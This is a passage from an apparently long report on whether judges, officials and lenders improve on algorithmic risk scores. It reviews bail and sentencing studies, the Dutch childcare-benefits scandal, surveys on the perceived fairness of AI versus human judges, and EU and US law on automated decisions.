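Angelova and colleagues measured how well judges chose by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them get into trouble. If only 11 would have got into trouble had the 80 defendants with the tool's lowest scores been released instead, the judge's choices added three cases. The comparison does not count leniency as a mistake, because a judge who is more lenient than the tool's designers but accepts its ranking would release the same 80 people.

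Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they dealt with the selective labels problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This is a guess about the people whom judges detained, but it is fairly safe when many judges already release nearly all defendants below that score.

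About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their choices raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues also tried other statistical methods and definitions of trouble, and looked at separate groups of defendants. Each time, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool. Compared with a more sophisticated algorithm, 95% did worse.

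The researchers also report that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This more dramatic result is much less reliable, because the figure fell to 41% when they stopped adjusting for the time and shift of each hearing, and to 20% when they counted only missed hearings.

The judges seem to have prevented very little trouble by jailing defendants. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released got into trouble. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For every 1,000 defendants, that is about 132 people in trouble under the judges' decisions and 147 with nobody in jail. Jailing 170 people therefore kept about 15 out of trouble, though the estimate is uncertain and the true number could be anywhere from none to about 35. On the central estimate, more than nine in ten of the jailed defendants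 were wrongly refused release, because they would have stayed out of trouble.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, probably not by luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. But the records are too noisy to show exactly which judges belong to that 10%, so Angelova and colleagues compared a somewhat larger group of probable high performers, who handled about a fifth of the cases, with everyone else.

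The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts that went into its scores. They differed in how they used the rest of the report, which included the defendant's address and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted, such as a threat to a witness. The table compares defendants with the same score and similar records.

| Fact in the report | Change in chance of release, better judges | Change in chance of release, other judges |
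|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | −3 points | −9 points |
| No telephone number | −6 points | −10 points |
| Violent charge involving an adult | −4 points | −2 points |
| Aggravating factor noted | About 0 | +2 points |

According to Angelova and colleagues, an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number does little to predict whether a defendant will get into trouble, while the last two facts are real warning signs. The weaker judges were therefore too hard on people from elsewhere and too easy on people whom an officer had flagged. The better judges avoided favouring people with aggravating factors, though they were not especially tough on them.

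These habits explain only a small part of the gap. The weaker judges' choices raised the rate of trouble by 3.5 percentage points compared with the tool, and the researchers could trace only about 1 point of this to predictable use of the facts on file. The better judges' choices lowered the rate by 1.5 points, and their predictable use of those facts explains about 0.1 point of the reduction. Nobody has identified what else made the better judges better.

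The best evidence that human discretion can improve on a score comes from a court where most judges made little attempt to hear the defendant's side. Judges there usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked him nothing. Where judges did improve on the score, talking with the defendant probably wasn't the reason.

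Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set rather than from skill at forecasting. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to set cash bail, 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision helped people stay out of trouble, these judges would have better results even without ranking defendants any better than their colleagues did. That explanation would fit the view of D'Cruz and colleagues, who want institutions to look for the help that makes people reliable.

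The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. When a judge handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants, and most of the additional people detained were ones the tool recommended releasing. The better judges barely reacted. A judge who has just imagined a victim's suffering may feel that she is being careful when she detains other defendants who had no part in causing it.

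In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they put less weight on race and gender and more on mental health, addiction and money when deciding whether to set cash bail. The last three might explain a missed hearing. But the survey was small, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

### Leniency for young offenders in Virginia

The law gives judges more room for moral judgement at sentencing than at bail. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise go to jail or prison. Those with the lowest scores were recommended for an alternative, such as probation or a shorter jail term. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the score influenced sentences, but fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received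 one.

The clearest pattern in the overrides was leniency towards defendants under 23, who tended to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac link this leniency to a long tradition of treating young offenders as less blameworthy.

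Judges' overrides for young defendants are the nearest thing in the court records to what D'Cruz and colleagues want from a human. Youth raises a defendant's score and so counts towards locking him up, but judges see it as a reason to blame him less. They need no insight into the individual to do this, because his age is on the form. A legislature could get the same result by removing age from the score. The overrides show that judges were pursuing a moral aim that the score left out, but not that they understood anyone's circumstances.

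Stevenson and Doleac suggest that other researchers may have mistaken this kind of leniency for poor forecasting. That is a fair warning about studies that evaluate decisions only by what defendants did next, but it doesn't explain the results in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. There, 84% of judges did worse than the tool among defendants aged 25 or under, and 90% did worse among older defendants.

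In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew after its introduction, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences.

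Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less as the years passed. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research that found Virginia judges differed widely in what they knew about the tool and how closely they followed it. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. The judges' discretion thus spared some young offenders longer sentences, but judges also jailed some people whom the score had put in the lowest risk group.

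Judges in Virginia could ignore a recommendation for an alternative to jail without giving a reason, because the ordinary jail term still complied with the state's guidelines. They had to write a justification only when a sentence fell outside the permitted range. A judge might therefore have to explain leniency toward a high-scoring 20-year-old, but usually would not have to explain jailing a low-scoring 40-year-old.

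### Cover for lenient decisions in Kentucky

A score can also make leniency safer for the official. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentencing range, yet sentences fell after it was introduced. One possible explanation is that a low score gave judges a justification to cite if a lenient decision went wrong.

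Evidence from Kentucky fits this idea. Judges there received recommendations in some bail cases but not in others, and Albright used the difference to separate the recommendation's effect from that of the risk information. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. She suggests that judges had less to lose from a mistake because the recommendation reduced their responsibility for it.

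In a draft of the same research, Albright (2023) reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, research on the same state shows that judges ignored these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

A gap like this can arise even if every judge treats the two groups alike. Suppose one judge follows 90% of lenient recommendations and another follows 50%. The first sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Together, they follow the recommendation for 82% of white defendants but only 58% of Black defendants. Albright traces the racial effects to differences between decision-makers in how far they followed the recommendations. A court would need to know whether individual judges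 treat the groups differently or some judges follow the recommendations more than others, because training individual judges to avoid bias would not reduce a gap caused by differences between judges.

Officials might also need to make large corrections to Kentucky's score. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, a defendant received 2 points if she could not verify a local address and a year's residence in the area, and another point if she had no verified means of support. Low risk meant 5 points or fewer. A woman who had just fled to a new town from a partner who controlled her money would receive 3 points before anyone looked at her criminal record. A judge who asked why she had moved could discount those points, but judges could also use that discretion to refuse her release despite a low score.

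### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. During the 2010s, officials at the tax authority reviewed claims by hand and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, demanding repayments of tens of thousands of euros from some families. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (*Unprecedented Injustice*), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

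Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give benefit applications a risk score. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality data.

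The officials who reviewed these applications could see the applicant's file, but not why the system had given her a high score. An official knew that a mother's application had been flagged as suspicious but not whether the reason was a missing invoice or her nationality, so he could not discount the reason if it was a bad one. Parents could do little to help him, because the authority often failed to tell them which documents were missing.

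The tax authority's reading of the law, not the model, determined how much a family had to repay. Under that reading, parents had to return the whole benefit if they could not show that they had paid their full share of the costs. If childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €8,000 and the parents could prove only €1,900 of their €2,000 share, they would owe the full €8,000 because of a €100 gap. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a proportionate decision.

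Officials caused further harm through policies that the risk model did not require. Investigators stopped payments to all the clients of some childminding agencies they suspected of fraud, without first establishing what each family had done. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but each family it selected would still have faced ruin over a small error. Under a proportionate law, the biased model would still have discriminated against foreign parents by checking them more often, but far fewer of them would have lost their savings or homes. The scandal therefore suggests that adding a human reviewer achieves little if the rules forbid the reviewer to act on what they learn. It is much weaker evidence that software alone destroys empathy.

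In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo concluding that the authority had wronged the parents in one of the childminding cases and should compensate them. She had no power to change the decision herself, and her superiors did not act on her advice.

### Hardship and credit scores

Courts leave detailed public records of their overrides, but lenders mostly keep theirs private. There is very little evidence on how lenders treat hardship. There seems to be no good public study of how often human reviewers approve applicants because of an excuse like GH's, or of whether those borrowers then repay.

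Bank staff sometimes approve an applicant whose score falls below the cutoff, which banks call a "low-side override", or refuse one whose score is above it, a "high-side override". They might make a low-side override because they accept the applicant's excuse, but they might equally do so because of a large deposit or to keep a valuable customer. The number of overrides is therefore little evidence of how lenders treat excuses.

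British borrowers can add a note of up to 200 words to their credit file to explain an entry. GH could have used one to describe her partner's control of her money, and it would have reached lenders who did not know about her letter to the *Guardian*. Lenders must consider a note, but they do not have to change their decision because of it, and published figures on how often these notes lead to an approval are hard to find.

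The nearest evidence comes from other private decisions and is discouraging. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), which found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. They also cite research on guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, which found that differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines. Another study they describe found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not fit. Expertise may therefore help, but none of these decisions were about whether to excuse someone.

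To evaluate its own hardship reviews, a bank would have to compare the borrowers its reviewers approved despite scores below the cutoff with all applicants below the cutoff, since the reviewers were choosing from that group. Suppose 20% of the approved borrowers default, compared with 15% of borrowers just above the cutoff. If 30% of all applicants below the cutoff would have defaulted, the reviewers still chose unusually good ones. The bank can learn that 30% figure only by also lending to a few applicants below the cutoff at random, much as Knowles and colleagues propose for other reasons.

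### When discretion helps

Judges or officials can improve on a score only if they have relevant facts that it leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites data errors and unusual features of a case as reasons to allow overrides. When a child-welfare service's tool miscalculated some risk scores, call workers appropriately overrode its recommendation in most of the affected cases. But extra facts can also make decisions worse, as the out-of-state addresses did.

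The facts that reach an official may also be one-sided. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers recommended overriding the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain someone. A court that routinely passes warnings to judges but rarely looks for reasons to be lenient will tend to get harsh overrides, however empathetic the judge is.

Time matters because officials have to ask about most excuses and hear the answer. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that bail hearings last two to five minutes. That may be enough time to ask about a missed hearing, but hardly enough to check the answer with a hospital. None of the override studies varied the time available, so nobody knows how much lengthening hearings would help. The city's better judges worked under the same conditions as the weaker ones, so differences in time cannot explain why they did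 better.

Officials also need enough authority to act on what they learn. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers almost never overrode a risk tool's recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that they may have lacked independence. Judges have more formal freedom, but outside pressure can still affect how they use it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who got into trouble changed little.

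Feedback might improve judgement, although the evidence is indirect. More experienced judges were no more likely to be among the city's better ones, which suggests that judges learn little from years of making decisions when they seldom find out the results. Angelova and colleagues propose regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who later got into trouble.

Feedback could backfire if judges hear only about the failures. They would learn whom they had wrongly released but not whom they had wrongly detained, and might become harsher, as judges did after a shocking case. Better feedback would also cover the released defendants who stayed out of trouble, and show how the kinds of people a judge tends to jail behave when her colleagues release them. A judge who detains people for having no telephone could then see that most such people return to court when released.

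### Excuses that the records leave out

Even with complete feedback of this kind, a judge would not learn whether she was recognising excuses. The 3,142 lenient overrides in Angelova and colleagues' data probably include some for defendants who had a good explanation for a bad record. Others may have been for people the judge found likeable or people accused of offences she thought minor. As in the New York studies, the files do not include the judge's reasons.

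Angelova and colleagues' comparison is suitable for evaluating judges' forecasts, which the city's law required them to make. But it cannot show how well either the weaker or the better judges recognised excuses.

The missing reasons also make the racial gaps in Virginia and Kentucky hard to interpret. White defendants may have given better explanations, perhaps because they had better lawyers, or judges may have been more willing to believe the same explanation from a white defendant. Recording defendants' explanations and asking outsiders to assess them, as researchers would have needed to do in New York, could help distinguish these possibilities if the outsiders did not know the defendant's race. Virginia already requires written reasons for some departures from its guidelines, so asking judges to note the explanation they heard would add only modest work.

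## What people want from those who assess them

Written notes of defendants' explanations would help show whether judges recognise excuses, but not whether defendants care who recognises them. Kidder and colleagues left that question to future research. They asked how confident people are that an empathic human, or a language model, would notice what is unusual about their case, and how much accuracy people would give up to have someone assess them with empathy.

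People may change their preference once they know its drawbacks. A defendant might like the idea of a human judge, then change his mind on learning that judges, compared with algorithms, jail more people who would have returned to court. Neither preference settles how the court should treat him. Most of the evidence is about people's initial preferences, and very little of it comes from people whom a bank has refused or a court has jailed.

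### Feeling heard by a judge or an algorithm

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, rather than of the result. Psychologists have found that people accept a bad outcome more readily when they feel the decision-maker heard them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggesting that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. If this applies to bail, letting the 21-year-old explain his missed hearing might make him more likely to turn up next time, even if the judge learns nothing from it.

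A hearing could have this effect because he thinks his words may change the decision, or because being listened to shows him that he matters. Software can let him influence the decision if its output depends on what he says, but it's less obvious that it can show him he matters.

Chen and colleagues tested this with stories in which the decision always goes against a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one story, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail because his family depends on his income. Either a judge or an algorithm keeps him in jail. Some participants read that John had a hearing first. When the algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The researchers also varied whether anyone could tell how much each factor had counted in the decision.

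The first experiment, with 1,710 Americans, also included a dispute over a $2,500 camera and a sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the second experiment produced these averages:

| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

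Participants thought the judge was fairer than the algorithm, but a hearing raised both ratings, the algorithm's by a little under a quarter of a point and the judge's by just over a third of a point. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these two effects and conclude that a hearing before a machine may be worth about as much as one before a human.

That conclusion slightly overstates the evidence. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human and only 0.13 for an algorithm, though this difference was also not significant. A hearing added more for the human in both experiments, and when they are roughly pooled, the difference is on the edge of significance. An algorithm that gives people a hearing can probably produce some of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

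Clear decisions helped too, by about 0.3 points. An algorithm that gave John a hearing and a clear decision did about as well as a judge who gave him neither. This compares the best software with the worst judge, but there are judges like this. Judges in Utah set bail from a paper file, and judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied typically asked the defendant nothing.

### Why people think the algorithm is less fair

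Participants read that the judge and the algorithm were both highly accurate, but still tended to believe the algorithm made more mistakes. Chen and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for 29% of the fairness gap over bail. Doubts about whether the algorithm considered all the relevant facts account for 27%, doubts about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%, and doubts about whether John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap could shrink or disappear as people learn that algorithms are more accurate.

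If the estimates are right, though, about 70% of the gap would remain even if everyone believed that the algorithm was as accurate as the judge. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions, because the researchers measured these beliefs without varying them. The beliefs also overlap, so a participant who thinks software cannot grasp what jail would mean for a family's only earner might well say that it failed to consider a relevant fact. Her answer would count towards thoroughness, although her worry is close to D'Cruz and colleagues' concern about empathy.

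Their argument suggests that the gap should be widest where blame matters most. In the first experiment, the gaps were in the expected order, at 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. But the differences between them are well within the margin of error, so the experiment neither supports the prediction nor rules it out.

Good explanations can also narrow the gap. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) gave 4,250 people in Germany three stories about public decisions: an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move to a centre near his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Participants learned the decision and whether a human or a machine had made it. Some saw no reasons, some were told only that the decision followed the applicable regulations,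 and others saw the general criteria. The fullest explanations covered how the criteria applied to the applicant, or what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

These individual reasons raised fairness ratings more than general ones did. They raised ratings for machines more than for humans, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two.

The reason for a decision can be specific to a person without addressing their excuse. GH's bank could truthfully tell her that it would have lent to her if her file had shown no default. She would then know why she was refused, and might have a higher opinion of the bank's procedure, even though nobody had considered why she missed the payments.

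### Empathy or consistency

For *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) surveyed 793 students at the universities of Zurich and Lucerne between 2021 and 2023. They read about an AI that decides, with no human involved, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The versions differed in whether the AI always reaches the same decision when the same events have taken place, which Schenk calls mechanical objectivity, and in whether it can empathise with the accused and the victim in a way that influences its decision. Most students rated all four combinations, and the study collected 3,007 ratings.

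Consistency raised the students' acceptance of the AI by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and empathy raised it by 0.45, a statistically significant difference. Empathy mattered nearly twice as much to students who highly valued relationships and helping others as to those who valued them less. The second group cared about empathy and consistency roughly equally. Students interested in technology were slightly more accepting of the AI overall, but their interest did not make them care more about consistency.

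Consistency and empathy can conflict. Schenk gives the example of a driver who gets a parking ticket for being three minutes late after helping a friend look for her keys. A consistent warden fines everyone who is three minutes late, while an empathic one might let her off. The students wanted some of each, and together the two qualities added about 0.7 points.

Schenk's result suggests that people see empathy as something a criminal court should have, even when the judge is a machine. It does not show that they would trade accuracy for empathy, because consistency is different from accuracy: a court that convicted every defendant would be consistent but not accurate. Schenk also did not include a human judge for comparison, and the students had to imagine an AI with real empathy, which Kidder and colleagues say current systems lack. The result may not hold everywhere, since 69% of people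 in Switzerland have high or moderately high trust in the courts, compared with an OECD average of 54%. People who expect officials to treat them badly might value consistency more.

### Choosing at a stated cost

*Can Algorithms Help Us Decide Who to Trust?* (De Cremer, McGuire and colleagues, 2019) briefly summarizes the study that comes closest to a real choice. Each of the 136 online participants expected to work on a task with a stranger and received a score for the stranger's trustworthiness. The score came either from an algorithm or from a 15-minute conversation between the stranger and the leader of the study.

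Participants in a study by De Cremer and colleagues thought humans were more intuitive, more socially skilled and better at taking another person's perspective than the algorithm. But when asked which they would rather use, 61% chose the algorithm over the human. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 53% to 69%.

Many people apparently believe that humans are better at understanding others and still prefer an algorithm's advice about whom to trust. But the participants were choosing whom to trust, not being assessed themselves. Someone choosing a work partner wants a reliable forecast and loses little if the method is unfair to the stranger. The same person might want a conversation if she were the one being scored. The summary gives no accuracy figures for either method, so the 61% does not show how much accuracy people would give up for the method they prefer.

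A study of how people trade accuracy against empathy would have to distinguish a wish for empathy from a wish for a favorable decision. Suppose that out of every 100 applicants who would repay a loan, a bank's software wrongly refuses 10 and its loan officer refuses 15, but among those with an old default and a good excuse, the software refuses 60 in 100 and the officer 40. A reliable applicant with such a history should choose the officer even if she doesn't care about empathy, because he is more accurate about people like her. An applicant who knows he won't repay may also choose the officer, hoping to charm him.

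Researchers would therefore need to tell participants the error rates for people in their own position, then gradually raise the human's error rate. Suppose the software wrongly refused 60 in 100 people like GH. If she still chose the officer when he refused 65, but switched to the software when he refused 70, she would be accepting between 5 and 10 extra wrongful refusals per 100 to be judged by a person. Researchers would also have to check that participants believed the figures, since those in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* discounted what they read about the algorithm's accuracy. For bail, they would have to ask the public as well as defendants, because wrongly granting bail harms other people.

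### When a human only signs off

Many institutions let software recommend and a human decide. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested how people see this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using stories about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding a human with the final say eliminated the fairness gap, even when that human barely examined the case. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, including in how they treated the parties, but viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much like purely human ones.

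This suits institutions and makes it harder to use public opinion as a check on them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The Dutch officials who reviewed flagged benefit applications without knowing why they had been flagged came close to this.

However, participants may not have been naive. They might care less about a reviewer's insight than about having a person who is answerable for the decision, as even a hurried reviewer would be. If so, they want accountability from a human rather than empathy, and could reasonably be satisfied with a reviewer who never tries to imagine the defendant's situation. An experiment could test this by independently varying whether the reviewer has to answer for mistakes and whether she listens to the defendant.

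### People who might prefer the machine

A human reviewer fully closed the gap among white and conservative participants but only partly closed it among Black liberals. This fits the idea that having a human involved in the decision is less reassuring to people who expect prejudice from officials. It doesn't show that Black liberals preferred the algorithm, since they may have distrusted both.

Defendants who expect prejudice have some reason to want a formula, given how judges in the city studied by Angelova and colleagues treated non-white defendants after a shocking case. But the PSA's results for non-white defendants in Dane County are a reason not to assume that software is safer. A defendant would need to know the error rates of both the tool and the judges in his own county to choose between the two.

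People's preferences also depend on what is being decided. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions about traffic control, university admissions and some kinds of law enforcement. In some of these settings, people may fear favouritism more than they hope for mercy, but the preference for machines is far from universal.

Being heard also requires people to tell their story, a burden these experiments leave out. GH might have found it easier to type an account of the abuse into a form than to describe it to a clerk at her local branch, and a man with a stammer or poor English might prefer not to depend on how he comes across in a three-minute hearing. Others would find it insulting to explain such things to a machine.

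### What people are owed

Even a perfect survey would not settle how courts and banks ought to decide. If most people preferred human judges who needlessly jailed more defendants, that preference would be a poor justification to give a man jailed as a result. And if most people were content with a reviewer who glanced at the file for ten seconds, a defendant whose excuse she missed would still have reason to complain. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* treats the fairness gap as one reason to keep human judges, but not necessarily a decisive one.

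It also describes two accounts of what people are owed when a legal decision affects them. For the legal theorist Lon Fuller, courts are distinctive because people take part in their decisions by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedures respect people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". On both accounts, John is owed the chance to argue that he won't flee and to have the decision-maker consider his argument. Neither account obviously requires anyone to share his feelings. The PSA cannot meet this standard because it doesn't accept arguments as input. A language model might meet it if good arguments reliably changed its decision and irrelevant appeals did not. The laboratory tests suggest that this is true only some of the time.

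The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach sets a standard that would be harder for software to meet. Fair procedures treat similar cases alike, but somebody has to decide which cases are similar. GH and a careless spender, for example, might both have missed three payments. Lee-Stronach argues that in a structurally unjust society, algorithms on their own have too crude a model of which cases are relevantly alike, and that correcting this takes a kind of deliberation only humans can do.

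This is a good reason for people to decide what a lender's categories should be. It is less clearly a reason for a person to read every application, because people can decide once how to treat financial abuse and write that into a rule. They would still need to hear from borrowers whose situation nobody had thought of.

A human decision can fail these standards too. When a judge asks a defendant nothing, the defendant has almost no part in the decision. If he is owed a chance to explain himself, the court has not given him one, even if an onlooker might think the procedure fair.

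## The human reviewer in law and in the design of decisions

In many countries, someone refused by software can already ask for a person to review the decision. The rules differ on when the reviewer must step in and what the reviewer must do, and the European Union is rewriting some of its own.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain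 human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

GH lives in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 in 2025. The Act allows fully automated decisions more widely, but the people affected can still make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee simply approve an automated decision. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud. Staff had taken part, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million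 fine on Uber to Article 22.

Credit scoring is a harder case because one company usually calculates the score and another refuses the loan. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If the EU Court of Justice had agreed, the applicant would have had little protection, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no decision to justify. The Court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

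The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score for this to apply. A lender whose staff regularly approved people with low scores would have a better argument that the score alone did not determine its decisions. SCHUFA therefore gives lenders that want to stay outside Article 22 a reason to let their staff disagree with the software.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the scoring company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator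 has to weigh the company's interest against the customer's.

This ruling would help someone like GH find out that her application was rejected because of the old default. She would need to know that before she could explain the default. The bank would not have to say whether it considered her blameless, because the Court required an account of how the data produced the score, and her partner's behaviour was not in the data.

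### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, including one to the exception for contracts. At present, a lender may struggle to show that an automated decision was "necessary" if a clerk could easily have made it. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. The Commission also wanted to replace the article's current opening, which gives people a right, with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

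The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have wavered on whether to change Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change. A draft that the Council circulated in May 2026 brought part of it back. That draft seems to restore the language of a right, but under its explanatory notes a lender may still automate a decision that a human could have made. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft changes the paragraph on human intervention, so a refused applicant could still ask for a person to intervene.

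The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks can start only when the European Parliament has a position too. It still had none in late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The original Article 22 therefore remained in force in December 2026.

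### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. It bans a few uses, including two that resemble judgements of trustworthiness. The first is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people over time by their social behaviour or personality and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A lender that marked people down for the football club they supported would risk breaking this ban. The ban does not cover ordinary credit scoring based on repayment records.

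The other ban covers AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The Act exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool like the PSA would probably be allowed, since it is used after an arrest and relies heavily on the defendant's record. Its forecast of missed hearings isn't a forecast of crime, and a points table that a clerk can add up by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

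The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, except when companies use it to detect fraud. Lenders may still use it, but under stricter conditions. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for a tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

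These duties were originally due to apply to lenders and developers from August 2026. De Smedt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, reports a provisional agreement to delay them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring. The EU adopted that part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The two bans have applied since February 2025.

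Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly about monitoring the software. An overseer could satisfy it by noticing that a credit model was giving strange results for people who had recently moved house, without speaking to an applicant. Article 22 of the GDPR does more for an applicant with an excuse, because it entitles her to explain her point of view.

### Sentencing, credit and dismissal in the United States

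The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The best-known court ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges and received a six-year prison sentence. At sentencing, the judge mentioned his high-risk scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept the tool's method secret, the scores described groups of offenders rather than him, and the tool took account of his sex.

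The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor could a score be the deciding factor. The court also required written warnings to judges, including that the company keeps the method secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular individuals. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

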